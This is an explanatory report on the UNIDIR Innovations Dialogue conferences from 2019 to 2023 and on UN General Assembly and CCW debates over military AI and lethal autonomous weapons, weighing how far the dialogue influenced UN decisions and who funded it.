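# The UNIDIR Innovations Dialogue and UN Debates on Military AI

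## How the dialogue began and how UN disarmament bodies work, 2018 to 2021

The Innovations Dialogue is a yearly public conference on new technology and international security. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), based in Geneva, has run it since 2019. Diplomats, scientists, company staff, academics and campaigners attend, and each edition has a single theme. UNIDIR's page on the series, *Innovations Dialogue* (2026), lists themes from digital technologies in 2019 to the electromagnetic spectrum in November 2026, including AI in 2022 and 2023.

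Over the same years, governments have argued at the UN about two overlapping subjects, autonomous weapons and military AI. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. UN texts call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), a term that still has no agreed definition. Military AI covers every military use of AI, including intelligence, logistics and advice to commanders. It is hard to establish whether anything said at the conference reached the meetings where governments make decisions, but it helps to know who decides what, and by which rule.

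### Who decides, and how

UNIDIR, established in 1980, is an autonomous institute within the UN that chooses its own research but has no power over states. Its director at the time, Renata Dwan, described its work in the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2019) as promoting knowledge, generating ideas, facilitating dialogue and giving advice. Between June 2018 and April 2019, the institute held more than 57 events and produced over 30 publications. It also served as technical consultant to two groups of government experts, one on nuclear disarmament verification and one on outer space. Voluntary contributions pay for nearly all of this work. In 2018, donors earmarked almost 85 per cent of that money for particular programmes or activities, which presumably gives them some say over what UNIDIR studies. The dialogue is one of dozens of UNIDIR events,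 so its importance to diplomats can't be inferred from evidence that they value the institute.

The First Committee is the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, and every UN member state sits on it. Each autumn it considers draft resolutions, which need only a majority to pass, and sends the ones it adopts to the full Assembly for a final decision. Many texts pass "without a vote", which means only that no state asked for one, so some states may have had doubts they didn't raise.

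A General Assembly resolution can direct the UN's own work, for example by ordering a report from the Secretary-General, putting a subject on next year's agenda or setting up a group to study it. It can't impose disarmament obligations on governments, for whom it is only a recommendation. The Assembly words its resolutions accordingly. In the text that became resolution 73/32, printed in the UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2018), it "requests" action from the Secretary-General and UNIDIR but only "invites" and "calls upon" member states. Resolutions still have political weight. They put positions on record and can open treaty negotiations, though any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

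Diplomats often call the UN's disarmament bodies its "disarmament machinery". Bangladesh's *Statement by Mr. Nirupam Dev Nath* (2019) lists the three main parts as the First Committee, the Conference on Disarmament and the UN Disarmament Commission. The list doesn't include the body where most discussion of autonomous weapons has taken place, because that body belongs to a treaty with its own members and meetings.

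That treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties add rules through protocols, such as the one on blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Although it is called a group of experts, its delegates speak for their governments. Outsiders also take part, and the chair's summary of the Group of Governmental Experts (2019) records contributions from lawyers, military personnel, technical experts and civil society.

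Both the CCW's parties and the GGE decide by consensus. A delegation can let through wording it dislikes by staying silent, but a single objection blocks a text, even if more than a hundred other delegations favour it. One argument for the rule is that any text adopted has at least the acquiescence of the states most likely to build the weapons in question. A majority in the General Assembly can adopt stronger language over those states' objections, but they can then ignore it. Most of the later disputes about where to negotiate on autonomous weapons stem from this trade-off.

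### A one-day seminar, by request

India first put science and technology on the First Committee's agenda in 1988 and revived the subject in 2017, when it proposed a Panel on Science and Security (Permanent Mission of India, 2017). Up to 18 independent experts would have been appointed for a two-year study, meeting in Geneva and New York and reporting to the General Assembly through the Secretary-General. UNIDIR would have assisted the panel.

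The text India submitted a year later contained no such panel. In paragraph 6, the Assembly asked UNIDIR to hold a "one-day focused informal seminar" in Geneva the following year, so that "relevant stakeholders" could discuss current developments in science and technology. The request came with no money, and UNIDIR was to pay for the seminar from voluntary contributions. India submitted the draft on 30 October 2018 with Austria, Bhutan, the Central African Republic, Croatia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven more states joined as sponsors, including Canada, Japan and Switzerland. No permanent member of the Security Council sponsored it. The First Committee adopted the text without a vote on 8 November, and the General Assembly did the same on 5 December.

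UNIDIR held the seminar on 19 August 2019 at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, and called it the Innovations Dialogue. Germany, India, Qatar and Switzerland paid for it, and all but Qatar had sponsored the resolution. India's disarmament ambassador said in *Opening Remarks by Ambassador (Dr.) Pankaj Sharma* (2019) that India's partners had supported the initiative "both through ideas as well as funding".

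The formal process therefore created the dialogue before the dialogue could have any influence on it. States wrote the mandate, some of the same states funded the dialogue, and their representatives opened the meeting. If the same phrases later appear in the dialogue's reports and in a UN resolution, that may be because the same states helped produce both.

UNIDIR itself turned the single seminar into a yearly series. The Assembly had asked for one day in one year, but Dwan's report, dated a month before the event, already described "an annual seminar" held at the Assembly's request. Two later UNIDIR conference reports, *Life Sciences, International Security and Disarmament* (Anand, 2020) and *Deepfakes, Trust & International Security* (Anand and Bianco, 2021), also traced the whole series to the 2018 resolution. That is accurate for the first edition but overstates the resolution's role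 in the later ones. In December 2019 the Assembly welcomed the seminar but did not ask UNIDIR for another. By 2020 the regular donors to UNIDIR's technology programme (Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft) were funding the series.

### What kind of forum it is

Scholars of diplomacy sort talks into tracks. Track 1 is official diplomacy between governments, and track 2 is unofficial talks among academics, campaigners or retired officials. In a track-1.5 forum, officials and non-officials talk together without negotiating or binding their governments.

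The dialogue meets that definition. The 2019 event involved no negotiations, and its agenda lists ambassadors from India, Germany and Switzerland and a Qatari brigadier general alongside an IBM researcher, several think-tank analysts and a specialist from the Finnish nuclear safety authority.

Track-1.5 meetings are typically small and closed, so that officials can float ideas without having them attributed to their governments. UNIDIR instead streamed the 2019 conference on UN Web TV, and its *Innovations Dialogue 2019* (2019) offers recordings and speakers' slides to the public. The 2021 edition drew nearly 1,000 people, in the room and online. Officials on camera will probably stay close to their governments' existing positions. Any franker exchanges happened in private and left no record. UNIDIR calls the event "multi-stakeholder", and perhaps the fairest description is a public conference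 with the mix of participants typical of track-1.5 meetings.

### The first edition, August 2019

The theme was digital technologies. Participants split into groups for introductions to quantum computing, distributed ledgers (the technology behind blockchain) and the Internet of Things, then came back together for a 40-minute session on AI titled "Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapon Systems". The speakers were Kobi Leins of the University of Melbourne and Arun Sukumar of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, and Lydia Kostopoulos moderated. The topics on the agenda were escalation in cyber conflicts, strategic command and control, and data analysis for strategic decisions.

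UNIDIR chose the last three words of the title deliberately. It wrote in its conference report, *Digital Technologies & International Security* (2019), that it wanted to cover technologies "not currently on formal international security and disarmament agendas". AI in weapons was already on the GGE's agenda, but other military uses of AI were not on any formal agenda, and UNIDIR observed that states had yet to hold a sustained conversation about them. The Assembly had also mentioned "avoiding duplication" in the preamble to resolution 73/32, which may have encouraged UNIDIR to avoid the GGE's subject. The first dialogue was not designed to contribute to the negotiations on autonomous weapons, so it would be odd to judge it mainly by its effect on them.

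The speakers' main advice was to stop discussing AI as a single technology and break it into data, sensors, algorithms and actuators, which turn signals into physical movement. In a drone that follows vehicles, the camera is a sensor, its images are data, an algorithm picks out the vehicle, and the motors that turn the aircraft are actuators. Policymakers can ask different questions about each part, such as where the training images came from, what the algorithm mistakes for a truck, and what the aircraft can do after that mistake. The breakdown also shows why AI "beyond weapon systems" needs separate thought. A program that ranks targets for a headquarters has no actuator. It displays a list and a person acts on it, so a rule about machines that fire by themselves wouldn't cover it.

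Much of the remaining discussion was about data. The speakers wanted governments to understand what data can be used for before rushing to buy AI "solutions", and wanted ministries to consult each other. For example, a transport department might share or sell its traffic and vehicle registration records without asking the interior or foreign ministry whether this could create a security problem. The speakers also noted that countries approach AI differently, which avoids a single point of failure but makes it harder for good applications to spread.

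Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, gave the keynote by video link. She warned that UN processes may be too slow to produce rules for technologies that change this fast. She saw regular talks with the people who build these technologies as one way to keep up, and said the UN should make more creative use of its power to bring them together. She also asked for a better understanding of existing disarmament tools before anyone proposed new ones. Her advice was sensible but very general, and it gave delegates no text to take into a negotiation.

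Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group that took part, published an account of the day, *3 Key Takeaways from the Innovations Dialogue*. Its first takeaway was the need for clearer definitions, or at least a definite understanding of which technology, and which aspect of it, people were discussing, because experts and policymakers could otherwise talk past each other. The account reported a panellist's remark that some policymakers think of AI as a magic bullet, and described policy analysts as "hungry for a simple primer". The advice to split AI into parts was a first step, but it did not give diplomats a definition they could use, and the primers that UNIDIR was preparing covered the other three technologies.

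Shortly before the conference, Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, made a more fundamental criticism of how UN texts, including resolution 73/32, discuss science and technology. Its paper *Envisioning sustainable security* (2019) argued that these texts tend to treat innovation as "an inescapable, ungovernable force" to which governments can only react, even though governments commission much of it. UNIDIR's stated aim of helping states in "navigating the rapid pace of technological change" is open to the same criticism. In the concluding discussion, however, participants cautioned against the "tech hype" idea that any one innovation changes everything.

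The event had one traceable effect, a paragraph in India's next draft resolution, which Sharma introduced to the First Committee within ten weeks, on 29 October 2019. He said in *Statement by Ambassador (Dr.) Pankaj Sharma* (2019) that a prime takeaway from the seminar was the need for more such meetings between policymakers and practitioners, and that India had "with this objective in mind" proposed that states organise them. The UN General Assembly kept the proposal as the seventh paragraph of resolution 74/35, *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2019), which encourages member states to hold conferences, seminars, workshops and exhibitions on the subject.

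### The expert group over the same period

The GGE began a two-day meeting on 20 August 2019, the day after the dialogue, as the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) shows. The meeting ended at 03:08 on 22 August. In *While a few countries control the CCW* (2019), Ray Acheson, who follows these talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, called the content of the resulting report "disappointing".

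The report contained the group's best-known product, a set of 11 guiding principles, which the CCW's parties annexed to their final report that November. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all weapons systems, and humans remain responsible for decisions on using them. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* (2019) describes the one principle added that year, that the interaction between human and machine should ensure that any use of such weapons complies with international law. None of the 11 bans anything or creates a new legal duty. Article 36 noted that France and Germany nonetheless presented them as a political declaration.

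The dialogue came too late to shape ten of the 11 principles. Article 36 pointed out that the 2019 version added a single paragraph to a list that the GGE had finished by the end of 2018, before the dialogue existed. The GGE adopted the other principle, on human-machine interaction, within three days of the dialogue's conference, whose AI session had excluded weapons. A connection is possible but undocumented. UNIDIR is more likely to have influenced the GGE through its research. Dwan reported UNIDIR work on drone swarms that addressed human control over weapons, a central theme in the GGE.

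The next two editions of the dialogue moved further from military AI. In August 2020 it met online to discuss the life sciences, including gene editing, laboratories that run experiments ordered remotely, and what both might mean for the treaty banning biological weapons. The 2021 edition, on 25 August, dealt with deepfakes, which are convincing fake video, audio, images or text made with AI. Anand and Bianco reported a warning that a fake announcement of a nuclear alert could lead other nuclear powers to raise their own alert levels, and noted that no multilateral security framework explicitly addressed deepfakes.

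UNIDIR continued to work on autonomous weapons in those years. Its 2021 calendar lists two separate events on the subject, a session on data problems in military autonomous systems two weeks before the deepfakes conference and another a month after the conference on whether people can predict and understand lethal autonomous weapons.

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2021, and a CCW review conference was due to decide in December what came next. Delegations variously proposed a binding treaty, a political declaration, clearer guidance on existing law, or no further legal measures. They couldn't agree on conclusions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A draft of the group's report had proposed a new mandate to "negotiate an instrument". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), said that a small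 group of states including the US, the UK, India and Russia used the consensus rule to remove that proposal and the rest of the draft's substance. The coalition wants a treaty and isn't neutral, but its account fits the outcome, since the group sent the conference no recommendation on its future mandate. By the coalition's account, India, which sponsored open-ended discussion of technology in the First Committee, was among the states resisting a negotiation in the CCW.

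The review conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021 and agreed only to continue the GGE's work. On the fourth day, Acheson reported in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (2021) that closed consultations had produced a compromise text without a negotiating mandate. The GGE got ten days of meetings in 2022. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, its task was to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, Stop Killer Robots wrote that this fell "shockingly short" after eight years of discussion. The mandate did allow the group to take the CCW's existing protocols as an example, so a treaty remained conceivable. But any state could still block one under the consensus rule, which would apply again at the next review conference, in 2026.

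### What would count as a link

The visible traces a conference leaves in a negotiation are an unreliable sign of whether it mattered. The documents offer five kinds of evidence, which differ considerably in strength.

A mandate is the easiest thing to prove because it is in writing. Resolution 73/32 shows that states wanted this kind of forum in 2019, but it does not show whether they listened to it afterwards.

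Shared speakers and officials show contact between the dialogue and the UN debates. Nakamitsu addressed the dialogue in August 2019 and the First Committee that October, where she welcomed the GGE's guiding principles (Stop Killer Robots, 2019). However, her job would have taken her to both meetings anyway, and most of those principles predated the dialogue.

Shared questions or wording can suggest that one text influenced another, but it is easy to read too much into them, since both texts may have drawn on an earlier Secretary-General's report. Comparing the texts' dates helps mostly by ruling out influence.

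The General Assembly mentioned the 2019 seminar in resolution 74/35, but only to note that UNIDIR had held it. This shows that the Assembly noticed the seminar, but not that it used any ideas from it. If a delegation cited a finding from the dialogue to support a proposal, that would be much stronger evidence of use.

A participant's testimony can give a reason for what happened, which the other kinds of evidence lack, but it needs checking against the text and the witness's interests. The resolution does contain the paragraph Sharma described. His statement is weaker on the second check because India had asked for the seminar and helped pay for it, and so had a strong motive to call it fruitful.

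A shared speaker or a citation is not enough on its own to show that a decision changed. Showing that would require a draft from before the conference, a different text after it, and an explanation of the difference from someone involved. Between 2018 and 2021, India's paragraph encouraging states to hold more conferences comes closest to meeting this standard.

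## The 2022 and 2023 editions on AI and the New Agenda for Peace

After editions on the life sciences and deepfakes, UNIDIR devoted the 2022 and 2023 editions to AI. It held the first in New York on 20 October 2022, while the First Committee was in session, so diplomats who had come for the disarmament resolutions could attend without another trip. *AI Disruption, Peace & Security* (Anand and He, 2023) reports 26 speakers and nearly 1,700 participants in person and online, but doesn't say how many were delegates.

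The day began with a primer on AI, moved on to military and peacebuilding uses, and ended with two panels on "Responsible AI". As in 2019, UNIDIR steered the discussion of military uses away from autonomous weapons, this time towards command systems, intelligence, planning and logistics.

### What militaries wanted from AI in 2022

Margarita Konaev of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, named four advantages that militaries hope to gain from AI. Speed comes from shortening the time a commander takes to observe a situation, understand it, decide and act. Coordination means better communications and logistics among forces fighting in different places and by different means. Survivability comes from sending machines where people couldn't operate safely, and from making those machines smaller and more agile. Precision depends on image recognition,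 which can search video from many sensors for targets faster than analysts can.

Some of these gains carry a matching risk. A commander who decides faster has less time to notice that a warning is false, and if both sides speed up, a mistake can escalate into fighting that neither intended. AI can also lose precision through what the speakers called brittleness, when a system that does well on narrow, well-defined tasks fails in cluttered or unfamiliar surroundings. An enemy can also cause failures by hacking the system or feeding it misleading inputs. Anand and He concluded that AI might be less accurate than human operators on a complex battlefield.

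An example from the primer shows how hard "precision" is to define. Suppose a weapon has to classify people as civilians or combatants. Unless its accuracy is perfect, its designers may not be able to ensure both that it never mistakes a civilian for a combatant and that it never misses a combatant. A more cautious setting puts fewer civilians at risk but misses more combatants, so someone has to choose between those errors during design.

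Li Bin of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, covered nuclear weapons. States were researching AI for early warning and for locating an opponent's nuclear forces, and some had already deployed it. Better detection may make one state feel safer, but it can also make a rival fear losing its missiles in a first strike and give it a reason to launch early in a crisis. Experts still disagreed about which decisions machines could take over, but Anand and He reported general agreement that humans should keep the critical decisions in nuclear command and control, because AI was unpredictable, hard to understand and brittle. A public exchange between a Chinese and an American academic on this subject is a good use of a track-1.5 forum, though neither spoke for a government.

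Anand and He described military uses of AI at the time as "rudimentary and not at scale". Most were in intelligence and surveillance, and AI's value in combat was unproven. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said adoption was slow partly because militaries typically take 10 to 15 years to buy and deploy a technology, and at least two years under the fastest procedures. These were fair judgements in October 2022, but they dated quickly. In the institute's annual report for 2023 (United Nations, 2024), UNIDIR's director wrote that AI was enhancing military capabilities "on a dizzying scale and at an astonishing pace".

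### The case for "Responsible AI"

The 2022 speakers described responsible AI as a way of governing AI through principles that cover a system's whole life, from research to retirement. They argued that harm usually results from many decisions by the people who design, build, buy and use a system, and that shared principles such as fairness, reliability and accountability can guide those people. Each organisation also needs tests, impact assessments and documentation, with named people responsible for them. Systems that pass these checks earn trust, which speeds up adoption.

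Speakers described several working examples. The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and followed them with a plan of more than 60 lines of effort, each assigned to a particular office. Microsoft requires its engineers to report sensitive uses, such as those that could cause injury or threaten human rights, for extra review. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 with the support of its 193 member states. The first two examples are rules that an organisation wrote for itself, and none of the three is a treaty.

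The approach has an advantage over a ban on particular weapons because it covers design choices and software that never fires anything. It is weaker where principles conflict. Anand and He acknowledged that the most accurate systems may be the hardest to understand, and a commitment to "reliability" wouldn't help the designers of the weapon above decide which error to prefer. An organisation that writes its own rules can also waive them, and the approach gives states no way to check each other's compliance. The last step of the argument also conflicts with traditional arms control, which aims to restrain a technology, because Responsible AI is partly a way to get it into use sooner. The 2022 speakers recommended human oversight, testing and controls on the spread of dangerous knowledge, but the conference report contains no proposal for new binding rules between states.

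### Geneva, June 2023

UNIDIR returned to the topic of AI at its Innovations Dialogue in Geneva on 27 June 2023. More than 2,000 people took part, 25 per cent more than in 2022, according to the director's report to the United Nations. By mid-2023, large language models had made AI a political priority, and UNIDIR wanted less theory and more discussion of particular kinds of warfare. It also added autonomous weapons to the programme, having excluded them from the 2019 AI session.

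The speakers listed in UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2023* (2023) were closer to operations and procurement than those of the year before. The land panel included a legal adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a Japanese colonel, a Korean specialist in unmanned vehicles and a researcher from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The naval panel included a Brazilian navy commander, an Australian military lawyer and an engineer from Israel Aerospace Industries. The air panel included Airbus's programme head and the German defence ministry's planner for the Future Combat Air System, a European project to build a fighter with accompanying drones. The fourth panel covered cyberspace, outer space and the "cognitive" domain (roughly, attempts to influence what people believe). Its speakers came from Microsoft, the satellite company OneWeb and the Russian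 International Affairs Council.

Splitting the subject by domain makes sense because the same software poses different problems in different places. A system that picks out ships on the open ocean operates near far fewer civilians than one that picks out vehicles in a city, so a rule that works for one may be useless for the other.

### Should states hold regular talks on military AI?

The last panel ran for 70 minutes and came closest to the work of the UN's formal bodies. UNIDIR asked speakers whether states needed a "mechanism for regular institutional dialogue" on military AI and, if so, what form and purposes it should have. Speakers who thought states didn't need one were to explain why and suggest alternatives. Such a mechanism would be a standing forum with a mandate and scheduled meetings. Diplomats knew the phrase from the UN's talks on cybersecurity, but no such forum existed for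 military AI. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* noted that autumn that the UN had so far discussed military AI mainly in the GGE.

UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, moderated a panel of five officials:

- Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN, the keynote speaker in 2019
- Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control
- Marcel de Vink, Dutch vice-minister for political affairs
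- Hyun Woo Cho, South Korea's ambassador for international security affairs
- Omar Al Olama, minister of state for AI in the United Arab Emirates

UNIDIR's page on the event lists the question and the speakers' names but not their answers, and its page on the series refers viewers to a recording on YouTube. The speakers' individual positions can't be inferred from their presence, but three of the four governments had set out their approach earlier in 2023.

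The United States wanted agreement without new law. In a written reply to the news site Breaking Defense that March, the State Department (2023) said it was time to build consensus on responsible military use, and offered its new Political Declaration, a set of "non-legally binding guidelines", as a starting point. Stewart had argued that AI analysis could help commanders avoid unintended engagements and reduce civilian casualties (*United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

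The Netherlands and South Korea already had their own forum, the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). They held the first one in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with about 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reported that 57 states agreed on a joint Call to Action, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain* (Kang, 2023) reported that South Korea's foreign minister, Park Jin, appealed at the summit for responsible military use of AI and that his government promised to host the next one.

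REAIM's Call to Action included a request for more dialogue on military AI, but GCSP's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2023) noted that it gave no specifics about how or where this would happen, beyond the promise of a second summit. REAIM's two hosts then sent officials to discuss almost exactly that question on the dialogue's June panel. UNIDIR had also helped to organise the summit, so the panel probably grew partly out of REAIM. No Chinese or Russian official took part, so the panel couldn't test whether the states that would matter most to a UN forum wanted one.

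### The New Agenda for Peace

In July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres published his New Agenda for Peace, a policy brief that makes recommendations to states and has no legal force. It made two main proposals on military technology. One was that states conclude a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026, a deadline they have missed. The instrument would prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. The other proposal was that states develop norms, rules and principles for military AI through a multilateral process involving industry, academia and civil society. This proposal had no deadline and did not specify whether the results should be binding.

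Guterres outlined both proposals to the Security Council on 18 July, at the meeting transcribed in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*. The June panel had taken place exactly three weeks earlier, so it could have contributed to the proposals.

The dialogue almost certainly did not prompt the New Agenda's call for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Guterres had called for a ban on such weapons since 2018, before the first dialogue. His 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, which first promised the New Agenda, already listed autonomous weapons among the risks it would address. The panel's question was about a forum for talks rather than a prohibition, and the US government preferred non-binding guidelines. The 2026 deadline probably had more to do with the CCW's next review conference, due that year, than with anything said in Geneva.

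The proposal for a multilateral process is a closer match because, like the panel's question, it covered all military AI and went beyond the GGE. Nakamitsu sat on the panel and headed the UN's disarmament office, which presumably contributed to the relevant parts of the brief, so an argument made on 27 June could have reached its drafters. But a Secretary-General's brief normally needs clearance from several departments before publication, and three weeks would have left time for small changes at most. The proposal could just as easily have influenced the panel. If UN officials were already working on it, UNIDIR may have picked its question because those officials wanted to hear how governments would respond.

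The idea was being widely discussed anyway. In April, CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) urged the United States to work with its closest allies to make the US declaration multilateral. In July, shortly before the Security Council met, Simon Cleobury, a former British deputy disarmament ambassador, reviewed the possible venues in his GCSP paper, including a new body, a committee of the Conference on Disarmament, a General Assembly working group, a wider remit for the CCW talks, and summits. He thought a General Assembly resolution on military AI could come soon, and one did in 2024. Cleobury mentioned REAIM and the Indian resolution that had created the dialogue, but not the dialogue itself or the panel that had discussed his question weeks earlier.

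The brief's wording also overlaps somewhat with that of the 2022 edition. The brief urged states to adopt national strategies on the "responsible design, development and use" of AI, a phrase quoted in a later UN press release, and Anand and He used a very similar list of stages. This is weak evidence, because the vocabulary was already common. GCSP's *Responsible AI Symposium* credits the United States with introducing the concept of responsible AI into defence, and notes that NATO had put similar principles into its AI strategy.

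UNIDIR's own account also counts against a link. The institute had good reason to claim credit in its director's annual report for 2023, which was addressed to the states that fund it. The report praises the New Agenda for Peace in its second paragraph and highlights the dialogue's record attendance, but it doesn't connect the two. It does claim that UNIDIR's studies on AI helped the GGE make progress. A draft of the brief from before 27 June that lacked the military AI proposal would reopen the question. Without such a draft, the panel looks like one of several places where people were discussing an idea that Guterres was about to endorse.

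### Who paid and who spoke

Microsoft and the governments of Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland funded the UNIDIR programme that organised the 2022 edition, and Microsoft employees spoke at both the 2022 and 2023 editions. Technology companies and well-armed states often prefer voluntary principles, which they can apply themselves, over binding treaties. One might therefore suspect that the funding tilted the dialogue towards voluntary principles.

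For Microsoft, the speaker lists give this suspicion only limited support. The company had one of 26 speakers in 2022 and one of 23 in 2023. Its 2023 speaker, Kaja Ciglic, sat on the panel about new domains, while the panel on future talks consisted entirely of officials. The 2022 edition is more open to criticism. Daniel Kluttz of Microsoft spoke on putting Responsible AI into practice, alongside a Brazilian diplomat and representatives of Sony and the US Department of Defense. People who run voluntary programmes will naturally describe them, and Anand and He then gave two paragraphs of their report to Microsoft's internal procedures.

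Governments give UNIDIR far more money than Microsoft does. In 2023, Microsoft gave $200,000 of the $12.5 million total, or under 2 per cent, although its share of the technology programme's budget was presumably larger. Germany gave $3.6 million and the United States almost $1.2 million. Of the four governments on the last panel, only the United Arab Emirates did not donate that year. South Korea's contribution rose from $80,000 in 2023 to $470,000 in the first three months of 2024, perhaps because it was preparing to host the second REAIM summit.

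UNIDIR's formal position is that it is autonomous and that its publications don't necessarily reflect its sponsors' views. The chair of its board, Shorna-Kay Richards, pointed to that autonomy and to donors from all regions at a 2025 seminar, described in the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Emerging Technology in International Peace and Security* (2025). The range of donors is a real safeguard, because all five permanent members of the Security Council contributed in 2023 and they disagree about what they want from the UN on military AI. But only 6 per cent of UNIDIR's income that year came without conditions on its use, and donors who can't dictate its conclusions can still choose which subjects to fund. The director's report to the United Nations described the decline in unconditional funding as a risk to the institute's autonomy.

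The clearest sign of a tilt is that neither Stop Killer Robots nor Article 36 had a speaker in either year. The ICRC, which has asked states for new binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021, had one speaker, on the land panel. This doesn't show that a funder asked for these groups to be left out, and a conference about AI beyond weapons had some reason to look elsewhere for speakers. That reason was weaker in 2023, when autonomous weapons were on the programme, and UNIDIR could have met much of the objection by adding a treaty advocate to the final panel. UNIDIR has since continued to work with Microsoft, including on a roundtable on AI, security and ethics. Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* covers one of the roundtable's 2025 sessions.

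## Autonomous weapons in the General Assembly and the expert group, 2023 to 2026

In autumn 2023, Austria took the issue of autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, where no single state could block a text as it could in the GGE. Austria had 43 co-sponsors for its draft resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Next steps for treaty on killer robots laid out* (2024). The Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, as recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023).

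In the resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, summarise them in a report and annex the originals. It also asked him to invite views from international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for the following year but didn't propose negotiations. It wanted states to deal with the problem "in particular through" the GGE.

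Russia objected anyway, and its delegate told the First Committee that the text sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). This makes more sense as an objection to the venue than to the content, because once the Assembly has the subject on its agenda, a majority can ask for a little more each year.

In the preamble, the Assembly acknowledged the contribution of international and regional conferences and named four from 2023: the REAIM summit in The Hague and meetings in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago. It didn't name the dialogue, although the June 2023 edition had autonomous weapons on its programme. Governments hosted all four conferences, so the omission may reflect diplomatic courtesy. The Assembly also thanked "United Nations entities", which would include UNIDIR, but didn't specify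 what the institute contributed.

### What states told the Secretary-General

Guterres released his report, A/79/88, on 6 August 2024. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from other contributors. There were fewer submissions than countries because some states replied jointly, such as the 22 Ibero-American states that sent a communiqué from their 2023 summit. Although the Assembly had invited industry to reply, the report lists no companies among its respondents. By contrast, Microsoft, Sony and Airbus had all sent speakers to the dialogue.

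*Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), Guterres's United Nations report, attributes most positions to "several" or "many" states without counting them. Its summary therefore presents the arguments well but gives little indication of how much support each had.

Many states favoured a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't be used in line with international law and regulate the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects their operators can't predict or limit. A weapon that attacks only radar stations might be allowed if its operators confine it to a set area and period and can switch it off. Several states wanted to put such rules in a binding treaty to clarify how existing law applies and fill gaps in it.

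Other states thought existing law was sufficient. International humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon that can only attack indiscriminately is already illegal, and a treaty banning it would seem to add little. But existing law leaves each government to judge its own weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires legal reviews of new weapons, though the report noted that no rule governs how states conduct them or obliges states to publish the results. Two governments could review the same weapon, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to be following the law.

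Some states preferred non-binding norms and standards for responsible development and use. These are quicker to agree on and easier to revise as the technology changes, and a government that would never ratify a treaty might still follow them. Several treaty supporters accepted voluntary measures, but only until negotiations produced binding rules.

By 2024 there was considerable agreement on what rules for autonomous weapons might contain, but very little on whether they would be binding. Agreement on the two-tier approach concealed much of this dispute, because a state could support the two tiers while believing that the ban already existed in law or that the regulations should be voluntary. Some states noted that an instrument could be either legally or politically binding.

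States also disagreed on whether a weapon needed AI to count as a lethal autonomous weapons system. Several wanted to exclude certain air and missile defence systems that have operated for decades. States suggested that human control should include the ability to limit targets, set boundaries on time and place, and deactivate the weapon, but one view was that no single standard of control would suit every system.

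In his own conclusions, Guterres sided with the treaty's supporters and repeated his call for a binding instrument by 2026. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He urged CCW parties to complete the GGE's work quickly, asked other states to join as observers, and encouraged the Assembly to keep discussing the subject, perhaps through informal consultations.

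The body of the report mentions neither UNIDIR nor the dialogue, though it notes that states cited other meetings, including conferences in Austria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, REAIM, and two expert meetings in Australia on legal reviews of weapons. UNIDIR is also missing from the list of respondents, which includes Article 36, Project Ploughshares and GCSP. As a UN body, UNIDIR may have felt that it shouldn't try to influence a UN report. Governments may have cited its research in their annexed replies, but if so, Guterres didn't include those references in his summary.

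### The Assembly's next steps

The Assembly adopted its next resolution on the subject, 79/62, on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the voting record in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024). In the resolution, the Assembly added international criminal law, under which courts can try individuals for war crimes, to the areas of law it said apply to these weapons.

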